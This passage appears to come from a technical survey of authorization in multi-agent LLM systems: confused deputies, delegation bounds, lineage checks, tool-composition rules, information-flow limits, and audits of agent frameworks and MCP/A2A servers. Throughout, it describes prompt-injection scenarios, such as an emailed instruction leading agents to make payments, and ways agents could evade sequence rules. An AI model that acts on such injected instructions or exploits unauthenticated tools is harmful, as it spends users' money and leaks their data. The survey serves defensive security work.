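Gallo therefore refines the definition by asking what the user is entitled to cause, directly or through others. The customer is entitled to cause the payment, so it is legitimate delegation. The compiler writes its statistics on its own behalf, to a file the user did not choose. Overwriting the billing file is different because the user picked the target and was not entitled to cause a write there. Under the refined definition, a deputy is confused when it uses its authority on a target the request designates, for an action the requester was not entitled to cause.

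Siu, He and colleagues (2026) use the term more narrowly in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They represent permissions as a graph and reserve "confused deputy" for cases where an authenticated user lacks a link to a resource that the agent can reach. Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. They would class the emailed payment request as indirect prompt injection, since its author is not an authenticated user. A product that claims to stop confused deputies may therefore cover the salary request but not the emailed one.

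### A bound that holds for every chain

Under the right assumptions, a gate can guarantee that delegation never increases authority. Suppose a request starts with agent *A*₀ and passes through *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on to *A*ₙ. Let *G*ᵢ be the set of privileges the operator has granted to agent *A*ᵢ, and let *E*ᵢ be the authority that the request carries when *A*ᵢ handles it. Assume that

- the request starts with no more than the first agent's grant, so *E*₀ ⊆ *G*₀;
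- every hop passes through a gate that sets *E*ᵢ₊₁ = *E*ᵢ ∩ *G*ᵢ₊₁, and no agent can change the result; and
- each agent, when acting on the request, uses only privileges in *E*ᵢ.

The claim is that *E*ₙ ⊆ *G*ᵢ for every agent in the chain, whatever its length. The proof is by induction on *n*.

For *n* = 0 there is only one agent, and *E*₀ ⊆ *G*₀ by assumption. Now suppose the claim holds for a chain that ends at *A*ₙ, and add one more hop. The new authority, *E*ₙ₊₁ = *E*ₙ ∩ *G*ₙ₊₁, is contained in the new agent's grant, *G*ₙ₊₁, and also in *E*ₙ, which by hypothesis is contained in the grant of every earlier agent. So the claim holds for the longer chain, and by induction for all chains.

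An agent in such a chain can use the request only for actions that its own grant and the grants of all earlier agents allow. An earlier agent may still use a privilege that a later agent's grant lacks. Gallo proves a related result from the weaker assumption that authority never grows from one hop to the next. It follows that the last agent cannot have more authority than the origin had, and that a privilege dropped along the way cannot come back.

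The proof treats all grants as sets of the same kind of privilege. In practice, O's grant names a task and P's manifest names a tool, so their literal intersection is empty. Gallo therefore uses a translation *T* between the vocabularies of neighbouring agents. The condition at each hop becomes *E*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *T*(*E*ᵢ), and a gate that also applies the receiver's grant uses *T*(*E*ᵢ) ∩ *G*ᵢ₊₁. The bound works as intended if the operator translates O's task into transfers of up to 200 euros to A or B. But a careless translation into "any transfer" would remove O's limit at that hop without violating the condition. The guarantee therefore depends on a correct translation, which somebody has to write and check.

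### When the receiver acts on its own authority

The assumption that each agent stays within *E*ᵢ is the hardest to guarantee. When P calls the payment service with its own credential, nothing makes the gate there apply O's limit, as happened with the request for 450 euros. In the proof, P's call starts a new chain, unconnected to the first, with P's entire grant as its initial authority, and both chains satisfy the theorem.

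Phones had this problem before agents did. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android app that lacks location permission but gets the phone's location through the system settings app. Adrienne Felt and colleagues named this pattern permission re-delegation in 2011. They proposed that when an app receives a message from a less privileged app, the operating system should reduce the recipient's permissions to those the two apps share.

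This enforces the missing assumption from outside, without relying on the receiver to behave well. But it hinders apps whose purpose is to offer a controlled service to others. Suppose a camera app takes a picture for a messaging app after the user presses the shutter. Under intersection, the camera app loses access to the camera unless the messaging app has that permission too. Developers can easily fix this by requesting more permissions for every caller, but that weakens the least privilege the rule was meant to protect. P would likewise lose the right to pay whenever O called it. The system also has to keep P's work for different callers separate, or a message from a less privileged agent could block a payment that O had properly ordered.

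### Proof-of-continuity

Gallo argues that the underlying mistake is treating possession of a credential as enough to authorize an action. An agent may hold its own service credentials, tokens from several users and permissions for individual tools. If any of these allows an action, an ordinary possession check passes, even when the request came from a source unrelated to that credential.

Gallo adds a third element to each privilege, so that an event is a triple (*o*, *r*, *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the lineage, the chain of steps that led to the action. Suppose that on Monday the user asks O to pay supplier A, and P makes the payment. On Tuesday the user asks only for a summary, but O follows an instruction in an email and P makes an identical payment. The two events differ only in their lineage. A gate that checks only (*o*, *r*) and P's credential must return the same result both times. To allow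 Monday's payment and refuse Tuesday's, it must also check something about the lineage.

Gallo derives a trade-off from this. A system cannot have all three of the following properties:

- its authorization decisions ignore lineage;
- its agents can hold authority of their own alongside the authority that comes with a request; and
- no request can cause an agent to use a privilege that the request's origin lacked.

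Services need authority of their own, so Gallo gives up decisions that ignore lineage. Under proof-of-continuity, each step must come with evidence that it continues the previous step, and it may carry no more authority than that step did. On Tuesday the chain begins with authority to summarise mail, so a payment cannot validly continue it, even though P has a valid credential for making one.

This is a useful way to describe the problem, and the reasoning is sound, although the central theorem nearly restates its definitions, since a decision that ignores lineage cannot depend on lineage. The theorem gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Gallo counts nonces (numbers that are valid once) and timestamps among the mechanisms that bring lineage back into the decision. But a nonce on Tuesday's request would be just as fresh as one on Monday's. It would stop someone from replaying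 an old request, but it wouldn't show that the user had wanted the new one. The theorem also doesn't count against every token system. AgentCap's tokens name a session and an intent, and delegated tokens point back to their parents, so its gateway already reads part of the lineage.

The evidence for each link raises harder questions. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge this evidence and leaves its construction to other work. For a language model, even the meaning of a link is unclear. O's request to P has at least two causes, the user's instruction and the text of the email, because the model read both before it wrote the request. Gallo's model covers only linear chains and leaves steps with several predecessors for later. If such a step received the intersection of its predecessors' authority, an email from a stranger would reduce O's authority to nothing, and the company could not pay any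 emailed invoice. If it received the union, or if the chain followed only the user's instruction and ignored the email, the email could influence any action the user had authorized.

The model permits P to start a new chain from its own privileges, as the compiler does when it writes statistics. Gallo acknowledges that a manipulated agent could present a requested action as its own idea, taking the action outside the original chain's limits. An operator can prevent this for payments by never letting P start a payment chain, but then P can't make scheduled payments by itself.

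Much therefore depends on the authority granted at the start of the chain. In Gallo's example, an agent that may only summarise a document meets a hidden instruction to delete files. The deletion fails because the original authority did not include it. But if the user had asked the company's agents to pay the week's invoices, paying a forged invoice from an approved supplier would be a valid continuation. Someone also has to turn the user's request into a set of privileges. If a model does this after reading the inbox, an email there can influence the original authority too.

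### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

The chain proof limits authority, but agents can also pass each other data. Ji and colleagues describe two colluding Android apps. One has access to Gmail credentials and passes them to the other, which has internet access and sends them out. Neither app borrows the other's permission, so intersecting their permissions when the data is sent would miss the leak if the second app is acting on its own behalf.

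A single agent that may both read files and send email can also leak a document, which is why AgentCap forbids some combinations of permissions. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) defines privilege boundedness, under which an agent's effective permissions stay within both its own capabilities and those that the tools in use declare. This property alone does not prevent harmful chains of tools, although Acharya and Gupta claim that it defends against them. An agent with both permissions can read a document and then email it out, satisfying the property at each step.

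Their composition rule is a better match for the problem. It is a function

*ρ* : *T* × *T* → {allow, deny, audit},

where *T* is the set of tools. For each ordered pair, it determines whether the agent may call the second tool after the first in the same run. An operator could set *ρ*(read file, send email) to "deny" while allowing the reverse order.

With 20 tools there are 400 ordered pairs to decide on, which is manageable if most get a default. The rule also has to apply no matter how many other calls come between the two in a pair. If it covered only consecutive calls, the agent could bypass it by checking the weather between reading the file and sending the email.

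Suppose an agent can read a customer's record, save text to a folder and publish the folder. Any two of these steps are harmless without the third. The agent can save notes on a customer without publishing them, publish a folder of brochures, or read a record before publishing something unrelated. A leak requires all three steps, so a rule about pairs can prevent it only by also forbidding a harmless pair. Muruaga's system allows finer rules because it can prohibit longer sequences, but even the full sequence is harmless if the saved text has nothing to do with the customer, which cannot be determined from the tools' names.

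The gate that applies the rule also needs the whole call history. If R reads a document and O sends the email, and each goes through a gate with its own log, each log contains only one call that looks harmless. Acharya and Gupta, whose design nobody has yet implemented, leave open how to prove that combining secure components keeps them secure.

### Why a monitor cannot observe a leak directly

A rule about sequences depends on which calls happened, while confidentiality depends on whether an outsider would have received something different if the secret had been different. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a single run and stops it when a rule is broken cannot enforce information-flow policies such as confidentiality. It can enforce only policies whose violation shows up at an identifiable point in one run.

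For example, suppose an agent reads the company's bank balance, which is secret, and then tells a supplier when to expect payment. Here are three possible agents.

| Agent | Message if the balance is low | Message if the balance is high | Does the message reveal the balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | "Friday" | "Tuesday" | Yes |
| Y | "Friday" | "Friday" | No |
| Z | "Tuesday" | "Tuesday" | No |

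Y and Z leak nothing, so a monitor that enforced exactly this policy would have to let them run. It would have to accept "Friday" with either balance for Y, and "Tuesday" with either balance for Z. Those are all four possible combinations, so it would also accept both of X's. No single run of X contains a violation, because the leak is the difference between two runs and only one of them takes place. A monitor that could rewrite messages might replace every date with "soon", which would stop X's leak but also keep the suppliers of Y and Z from learning the date.

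Practical systems therefore use labels as an approximation. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early example, ADEPT, which tracked the classification of everything a program read and gave the program's output the highest of those classifications. Acharya and Gupta propose a similar scheme for MCP. Each value inherits a label from the server that produced it, labels are ordered from public to restricted, and the gate refuses a call if an argument's label is higher than the receiving server's clearance.

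After reading the balance, all three agents would carry a restricted label, and the gate would block every message to the supplier, even a plain "thank you". This is safe, but it blocks Y and Z although only X leaks information. As an agent reads more material in a session, the session's label can only rise, until the agent can hardly send anything to anyone. Labelling individual values helps if ordinary code moves them. It helps less once a language model has read them, since any word the model writes may depend on anything in its context. Acharya and Gupta regard fine-grained tracking through a model as intractable for now.

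The operator can declassify a particular kind of restricted value, which means allowing it to go to a particular recipient despite its label. The company could, for example, declassify payment dates for suppliers. X's message would then pass too, and the company would accept that suppliers may learn a little about its balance.

### Undecidability

So far we have assumed that grants are fixed. But many systems let agents create other agents and pass on permissions, so the current matrix is no longer enough to tell what an agent could access. Saltzer and Schroeder ask, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer, we have to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on.

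In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman modeled access control as an access matrix and a finite set of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if so, performs a list of basic operations, which add or delete a right in a cell, or create or destroy a subject or object. The safety question is whether, from a given starting matrix, some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it before. The three proved that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

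The proof encodes a general-purpose computer in the matrix. The cells hold the contents of its memory, each command carries out one step of its program, and the right in question leaks if and only if the program halts. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

This does not mean that nobody can analyse a particular company's permissions. The result rules out a single method for all systems of this general kind, and several restricted kinds escape it:

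- If commands cannot create subjects or objects, the number of possible matrices is finite, and a program can in principle search them all. The search may be very slow.
- If each command performs only one basic operation, the question is decidable, though still hard in the worst case.
- If commands never delete or destroy anything and each tests for only one right, it is decidable. With two tests per command it becomes undecidable again.
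- In the take-grant model, where rights move between subjects by a few fixed rules, an algorithm can answer in time proportional to the size of the system.

An operator can keep the question of who could gain a privilege decidable, and make permissions much easier to audit, by limiting the number of agents and keeping delegation rules simple. Suppose the company has a fixed set of agents, and each can pass on only the privileges it holds. To check whether R could ever send a payment, the operator can list the agents that hold that privilege and follow the permitted delegations from them. If no path leads to R, then R can never send one. The question can become undecidable when agents can create further agents without limit and the rules for granting rights depend on combinations of other rights.

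Even a complete audit of this kind covers only who can obtain a privilege. It confirms that P can make payments, as intended, but does not cover which payments P should make.

### The actions a task actually needs

Ji and colleagues propose defining privilege escalation relative to the user's request. For a request *q*, let *T*_q be the minimal set of actions required to fulfil it. An agent commits privilege escalation whenever it takes an action outside *T*_q, where actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, with all their arguments. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, O's payment message to P is an escalation even before P does anything. The definition does not depend on who holds which credential, so it also covers harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow.

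A gate that knew *T*_q could refuse everything else. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this set is oracle-defined and often unknown in advance. One reason is that the right actions depend on what the agent finds along the way. If the user asks for payment of the approved invoices, nobody can list the recipients and amounts until R has read them. The gate would have to derive the permitted actions from the same inbox that may contain the attack.

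There may also be no single minimal set. R could find the invoices by searching for the word "invoice" or by opening every new message, so neither method is strictly required. An agent that reads a message twice has taken an unnecessary action, but calling that privilege escalation seems wrong. The definition works best for judging an experiment afterwards, because the researchers wrote the task and know what it requires. At runtime, the operator must substitute a grant for *T*_q. A grant wider than the task will let some unnecessary actions pass, one that omits something the task turns out to need will make the gate refuse legitimate work, and the same grant can do both.

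Siu and colleagues list the missing knowledge that a perfect judge would need: the user's objective, whether the work so far serves it, whether the next action serves it, which inputs acted as instructions for that action, and where those inputs came from. They present these as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate. Deleting a file, for instance, can be legitimate cleanup or sabotage, depending on who asked and why, but the request that reaches the gate may be identical in both cases.

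Combining the answers is difficult even with perfect information. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that, while ordering ingredients, finds text on a recipe website telling it to use a particular payment card. They class this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the user's objective. But their formal definition allows an instruction from an untrusted source whenever the resulting action serves the objective, and it separately requires every action to serve the objective. The condition on sources therefore excludes no additional actions, and the purchase meets the definition.

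Dropping the excuse would not fix the definition, because a user who says "follow this recipe" does want the assistant to take instructions from the website. The user has delegated the choice of ingredients but not the choice of payment card. An operator can write that distinction into a grant by protecting the card argument and leaving the ingredients open, but only for choices someone anticipated.

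## Deployed software: what is checked by default and what manifests declare

A grant restrains an agent only if a program checks it before each call. In 2026 several researchers examined whether existing software does this by default. Defaults matter because each developer must notice and add any checks the software leaves out.

### What agent frameworks check

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that already contains the loop in which a model requests tools and a program runs them. Mellafe Zuvic audited three of these: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit examined specific versions of their public source code to see what happens between the model's request and the tool's execution. To pass, a framework had to use fixed rules to compare the actual argument values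 with a policy. It also had to fail closed, which means refusing the call if the check itself goes wrong.

| Framework | What it checks by default | What it passes on without authorization |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Whether the agent has the tool and, in common cases, whether the inputs have the right form | All argument values |
| LlamaIndex | Whether the agent has the tool | All argument values |
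| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Whether the action is on a fixed list; the Stripe key also has a limited scope | Amount, currency, customer, price, quantity and redirect address, among others |

All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none authorizes argument values by default. If the invoice company built P with one of them and added no checks of its own, P could call only the tools it had been given, but it could send any amount to any recipient.

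Developers can add their own checks. LangChain lets them attach callback functions to a tool call, but Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call. Both general-purpose frameworks support human approval if the developer builds it in. When a model requests a nonexistent tool, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but records no security event, so operators need separate logging to notice such attempts.

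Mellafe Zuvic also ran the code. Given a fixed model output containing a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, LangChain made the change on a mock payment service. A similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the model's output was fixed, these tests confirm how the frameworks handle a bad request but don't measure how often models make one.

These findings come from one researcher's reading of three products. Stripe also operates a remote MCP server that may make further checks, but its internal code is not public. Mellafe Zuvic describes the findings as design choices that leave authorization to the developer, and does not claim they are vulnerabilities. A developer can close the gap for a payment tool by checking the recipient inside it, but other tools need their own checks.

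### What they check when agents delegate

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined what limits an agent when it receives work from another. They covered LangGraph again, two other frameworks for multi-agent systems (CrewAI and AutoGen), and MCP's authorization specification. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and derived eight requirements for keeping such an agent within its authority:

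- Every action traces back to a person's grant.
- Authority can only narrow when an agent delegates.
- A credential works only for the agent that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- Keys change automatically.
- Revocation promptly reaches every enforcement point.
- A tamper-evident log records every privileged action.
- Software outside the model makes the authorization decisions.

Dantuluri and Sundi judge that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of these by default. Their evidence is strongest for LangGraph, where they ran a real workflow with a script in place of the model and saw calls outside the agent's task go through. They inspected the code that executes tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP.

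Dantuluri and Sundi's result for LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's, and is more credible because the two used different methods. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so a score of zero is less damning than it sounds. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that does this job, so they have an interest in both the choice of requirements and the size of the gap. They also report that a "default runtime" failed against all four kinds of attack they considered. They built that runtime themselves, gave all its agents one broad credential and let the model decide what was allowed, so it was almost certain to fail.

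They rate MCP as a partial exception, but their ratings for it are not entirely consistent. One table gives MCP partial credit for key changes and revocation but none for audit, and another does the reverse. In both, they rate it as not narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another.

### Servers that do not distinguish between callers

Even if a framework sends unchecked requests, the tool server could still reject them, but to do this properly it has to identify the caller. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers from two existing collections, all written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript.

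They looked for a flaw they call caller identity confusion. Suppose a server logs in to the company's Slack workspace once, at startup, with a powerful credential. If it then accepts calls from anyone who can reach it, a stranger's program can read and post messages under the company's account. The stranger doesn't need to steal a credential, and Slack receives only valid requests from the server. The server could prevent this by checking on every call whether that particular caller is authorized.

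Their program, MCPAuthChecker, first finds where an incoming `tools/call` request starts to run code. It then follows the possible paths from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looks for an authorization check on each path. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program starts the server and tests whether a call succeeds.

Huang and colleagues found insecure authorization in 2,846 servers, or 46.4 percent. Adding up their breakdown by popularity gives these approximate counts, in which some servers appear more than once:

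- About 1,280 servers had tools with no authorization check.
- About 240 had tools that checked once, stored the result and reused it for later calls.
- About 1,640 had tools that checked during operation but relied on shared state in memory or on partial checks.

The same breakdown covers only about 5,400 servers, of which 2,554 were secure and the rest are the reported 2,846. Those 2,846 therefore appear to be closer to 53 percent of the servers the program classified. Huang and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 700 or so.

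The detector also makes mistakes. In a sample of 100 projects, it found 92 percent of authorization checks in Python and 90 percent in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates of 4 to 5 percent. A missed check can make a secure server look insecure, but errors of this size would not change the overall finding.

It is harder to say how many of the insecure servers are dangerous. The attack requires a server that an outsider can reach and that a legitimate user has already authorized. Many MCP servers run locally on one person's computer, and MCPAuthChecker tested local and networked servers through the same proxy, so the 46.4 percent includes servers that no stranger can call. In a preliminary analysis of 87 popular MCP-related projects, Huang and colleagues also found eight (9 percent) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The maintainers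 of several confirmed the problem. The two figures measure different things, but the 9 percent is the better guide to serious, exploitable flaws in well-known projects.

A server's popularity is weak evidence that it is secure. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), only 23 were secure by the program's criteria.

### Servers on the public internet

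*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) covers only publicly reachable servers. In four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including software registries, certificate records and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 different servers by exchanging MCP messages with them. Padilla then tested 414 of these with a program that examines their tool definitions and sends test requests.

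Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8 percent) did not use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on an account with a limited token instead of the user's password. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. Padilla tested only servers reachable without authentication, excluding those that returned authentication errors. The sample therefore contains few servers with strong login requirements, and 91.8 percent probably overstates the share of all public servers that don't use OAuth.

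In a separate, more informative count from the 21 July run, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23 percent) offered tools that anyone could call without a credential. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a larger survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40 percent of 7,973 live servers exposed tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The two surveys' samples differ too much to support a single percentage for public servers.

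Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names or descriptions indicated that they run operating-system commands. One server can offer several such tools, and some may run inside a sandbox where a command can do little harm. Padilla sent only harmless test inputs, so the count measures what the servers advertised. At least some of the danger is real, though, because the tests led to 68 vulnerability reports after manual review.

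Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, probably because many were experiments or temporary deployments. Padilla's 640 servers are a small fraction of the roughly 21,000 public MCP endpoints that the scanning company Censys had counted in May. The study does not cover local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority.

### What MCP and A2A leave to implementers

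Developers can often leave out authorization without breaking the protocol's rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision released on 28 July, makes its authorization scheme optional. Servers that support authorization over the web should follow the scheme, and servers that run as local programs should not. The specification's page on tools does require servers to have access controls, but developers can choose the method, the level of detail and where to store the rules.

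The scheme is useful where developers adopt it. Dantuluri and Sundi explain that each token names the server it is for, so a token for the mail server does not work at the payment server. The server checks the token itself, outside the client's model. But the scheme does not record which agents passed a request along. If agent O asks agent P for a payment and P calls the payment server, a valid token shows P's authority there but not that O asked for the payment.

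Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment may involve authorization relationships across several systems and organisations. A check at one server covers only the relationships that end at that server.

The July revision also changes how a server can recognise a caller. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a move to a stateless core that doesn't depend on a continuing connection. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the revision removes the opening handshake and the header that carried a session identifier. Huang and colleagues had proposed binding a caller's identity to a session during that handshake and checking later calls against the session. Servers can no longer rely on the protocol for this and must establish the caller's identity from each request, for example from a token. That should discourage developers from authorizing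 a caller once and trusting every later call, although a careless developer can still store one powerful credential on the server and use it for everyone.

A2A is stricter because it requires authorization checks, but it also leaves the rules to the implementer. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that the caller's identity is sent with the web request, outside the A2A message. When O forwards a user's request to P, P can authenticate O, but it can identify the user only if O's credential or another source provides the user's identity.

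The specification suggests that an agent authorizing a request might consider the skill, the action within the task, data policies and the scopes on the caller's credential. It doesn't define how to combine them. AGNTCY quotes the specification's statement that authorization boundaries are "defined by each agent's authorization model, not prescribed by the protocol".

A2A also lets an agent interrupt a task to ask for authorization. P could do this when O requests a payment of 450 euros to supplier A, and someone in finance could approve it. A credential obtained this way does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. But A2A does not define whether the approval covers only 450 euros to A, any payment to A, or any payment of 450 euros. That depends on P's code, on whoever issued the credential, or on an extension to the protocol.

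This flexibility is reasonable because the right limit for O, 200 euros, is too specific to build into a general protocol, and a fixed permission vocabulary would suit some businesses badly. But it means an operator cannot infer from "supports MCP" or "supports A2A" that anything checks recipients and amounts.

### A vocabulary for manifests

An operator who installs a gate has to write its rules, and a component's manifest is a natural starting point if it is accurate and narrow. Bühler and colleagues tested the accuracy of manifests for AgentBound, their system for confining MCP servers.

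They first needed a vocabulary. A literature search gave them 11 papers with practical uses of agents, from which they extracted 16 use cases, such as tutoring and fraud detection. They matched the actions in each use case to Android permissions and compared the result with the permission system on Apple's desktop computers. They then dropped permissions that make sense only on phones, merged closely related ones and added a few for desktop systems. The result has 18 capabilities:

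| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set environment variables, run commands, manage processes |
| Network | Make outgoing connections, accept incoming connections, use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read clipboard, write clipboard |

Environment variables are named settings that the operating system passes to a program. They often contain secret keys, so reading them is a separate capability.

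MCP servers don't come with manifests in this format, so Bühler and colleagues generated them. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in a directory of about 6,000 and could use 296. For each server, a language model read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, and a second model merged them into one. They did this once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's. The total cost was $99.25, or about 17 cents per merged manifest.

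Using AgentBound's vocabulary, a model judged from the servers' code that 83.1 percent of them needed outgoing network access, 79.6 percent needed to read environment variables, 74.1 percent needed to read files and 49.3 percent needed to write them. The servers' developers had not declared these needs.

A poor choice of terms can produce false declarations. In the run with Android's vocabulary, a few manifests listed text messages, the camera or precise location. Bühler and colleagues inspected the servers with those manifests and found that the servers ran commands to control a phone attached to the computer. The correct declaration was permission to run commands, which AgentBound's vocabulary includes.

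### The figure of 80.9 percent

Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of the generated manifests to the servers' maintainers and asked whether the capabilities were correct and whether any were missing. They report that the manifests were 80.9 percent accurate, but that figure is based on very few answers. About 74 percent of the requests, or 71, had no reply. Maintainers accepted 17 manifests and rejected 4, and another 4 were still under discussion. The reported accuracy matches 17 acceptances out of 21 final answers:

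17 / (17 + 4) ≈ 0.81.

Even if those 21 maintainers were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 92 percent. They may not be, because maintainers who reply to an unsolicited report may be more interested in security than those who ignore it. Maintainers explicitly confirmed 17.7 percent of all 96 manifests. The lack of a reply from the others is not evidence for or against their manifests.

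The maintainers' comments are few but useful. One maintainer pointed out that a server needed to read only certain environment variables. Another said that a server did not need to read files because it only contacted online services. Some suggested separating required capabilities from optional ones.

No maintainer reported a missing capability, so Bühler and colleagues give a recall of 100 percent, meaning that the manifests omitted nothing. This is weak evidence, since a maintainer can easily approve a list without comparing it with the entire program.

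A second comparison, which used the 48 most popular of the same 96 servers, did find omissions. Two of the researchers each spent eight hours reading the code of 24 servers and writing manifests by hand. They then compared the handwritten and generated manifests on 17 capabilities per server, or 816 yes-or-no entries. (Bühler and colleagues do not explain why they used 17 when the published vocabulary has 18.) The manifests agreed on 787 entries, or 96.4 percent. In the other 29, the model had omitted 23 capabilities and added 6.

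The 96.4 percent is less impressive because it also counts agreement that a server does *not* need a capability. Hardly any MCP server needs Bluetooth or a microphone, so those entries are easy to get right. Based on the shares reported for all 296 servers, the average server needs just under three of the four most common capabilities. Since the others are rare, an empty manifest would probably agree with the handwritten one on around 80 percent of entries.

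The share of manifests that were entirely correct, 28 of 48 (58 percent), is a better measure. Another 14 had one mistake, and the worst had four. The generator is therefore useful for first drafts, as Bühler and colleagues recommend, but an operator who applied its output without review would usually end up with an incorrect manifest within a few servers. The handwritten manifests could also contain mistakes, since only one person read each server's code.

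### Omissions fail loudly, excess permissions silently

At run time, whether a manifest declares too little or too much matters more than how many mistakes it contains. AgentBound refuses everything the manifest does not list. If the manifest for P's payment server omits network access, the first payment fails and somebody notices. If the missing capability serves a rarely used function, the failure may come months later, perhaps during an urgent task, but it still appears as an error.

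An unnecessary permission causes no error, so normal tests of whether a server works don't reveal it. If a payment server's manifest also allows it to read files, payments go through as before. The extra permission has an effect only when a flaw or a hostile update leads the server to use it, and then the gate allows the access.

The 23 omissions would therefore have caused most of the visible trouble, while the 6 additions would have created unnecessary exposure. Which kind predominates is not completely certain. Bühler and colleagues also report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, and these do not fit the counts. If *T* is the number of capabilities that both manifests list, then

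precision = *T* / (*T* + 6) and recall = *T* / (*T* + 23),

so recall should be lower than precision. They may have averaged the two measures over servers, which can reverse the order, but they do not describe doing so.

Omitting needed permissions from a manifest can also lead to excessive permissions later. A developer whose server has just failed at a customer's site has a strong reason to add permissions and little reason to remove any. An operator under the same pressure may approve a whole directory when the server needed one file. A gate that records which permissions a server uses would give the operator evidence for narrowing them later, although a permission unused for a month may still be needed at the end of the year.

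Android developers had this problem before MCP existed. In 2011 Adrienne Felt and colleagues built Stowaway, a program to detect unneeded permissions in Android apps. They tested which permissions Android's system functions required, then compared the functions each app called with the permissions in its manifest. About a third of the 940 apps requested permissions they did not need. Most of those requested only a few extra, and Felt and colleagues found evidence that developers were trying to follow least privilege but struggled with incomplete documentation. Android enforced its manifests, so an app with too few permissions failed while an app with too many ran normally, which gave developers an incentive to request too many. MCP manifests would create the same incentive if they were enforced.

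### Privileged operations in the code

Researchers can also find out what MCP software does by searching its code instead of reading manifests. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, examined 2,562 MCP applications from an online marketplace. Their program looked for calls to functions that can affect security and grouped the functions by resource.

| Resource | Applications with such calls | Share of 2,562 |
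|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting processes | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Network access is the most common need here, as in AgentBound's results, but file access is much rarer, at 24 percent compared with the 74 percent that AgentBound's generator marked as needing to read files. The samples explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues studied a broad marketplace and Bühler and colleagues studied the most popular servers. Li and colleagues also matched known function calls and skipped third-party libraries, so they would miss a server that opens files through a library. A language model that reads the documentation may catch such cases, but it may also report a need that the code does not have, as one maintainer's comment about file access suggests.

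Li and colleagues found more privileged calls in total among projects with ten or fewer GitHub stars than among popular ones, and suggest that less-reviewed projects lack safeguards. But the total may be higher simply because there are more of these projects. In Huang and colleagues' sample, 85 percent of servers were in the lowest popularity group, those with up to about 50 stars.

A function call in the code does not prove excess permission either. A backup server has to read files, and another server may contain file-reading code that it never runs in normal use. Measuring excess properly would require the developer's own manifest, a record of the server's behaviour over a long period of realistic use, and a judgement about the permissions it did not use. None of these studies has all three. AgentBound comes closest, but it compares a generated manifest with a person's reading of the code,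 not with observed behaviour.

### Accurate but too broad

A manifest can be accurate and still restrain very little. Suppose a weather server has to contact one forecasting service and read one secret key. In AgentBound's vocabulary, its manifest would correctly list outgoing network access and permission to read environment variables. Taken literally, those entries also let the server read every key in its environment and send them all to any address.

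Such combinations are common. Since 74.1 percent of AgentBound's 296 servers needed to read files and 83.1 percent needed outgoing network access, at least

74.1 + 83.1 − 100 = 57.2 percent

needed both. By the same reasoning, at least 62.7 percent needed both environment variables and the network. Most of these manifests, however accurate, would permit a server to collect private data and send it out if nothing narrowed them. They would also be of little help to a reviewer, because a dangerous server and a harmless one would often have the same entries.

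Counts of excess permissions also do not capture this problem. Under Stowaway's definition, an Android app that contacts one website and requests internet access has no excess permissions, even though the permission covers every website. The proportion of apps with more authority than they needed was therefore probably well above a third.

AgentBound deals with this by turning each general capability into specific permissions when a server starts. For the agent that writes documentation, the user approves reading one source directory, writing one file and connecting to one website. If the agent asks for a type of access that the manifest does not list, the engine stops the server. The specific permissions would keep the weather server away from other addresses and keys. A developer can put fixed permissions in the manifest in advance, such as access to the forecasting service's address, but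 the user has to approve any that change between runs.

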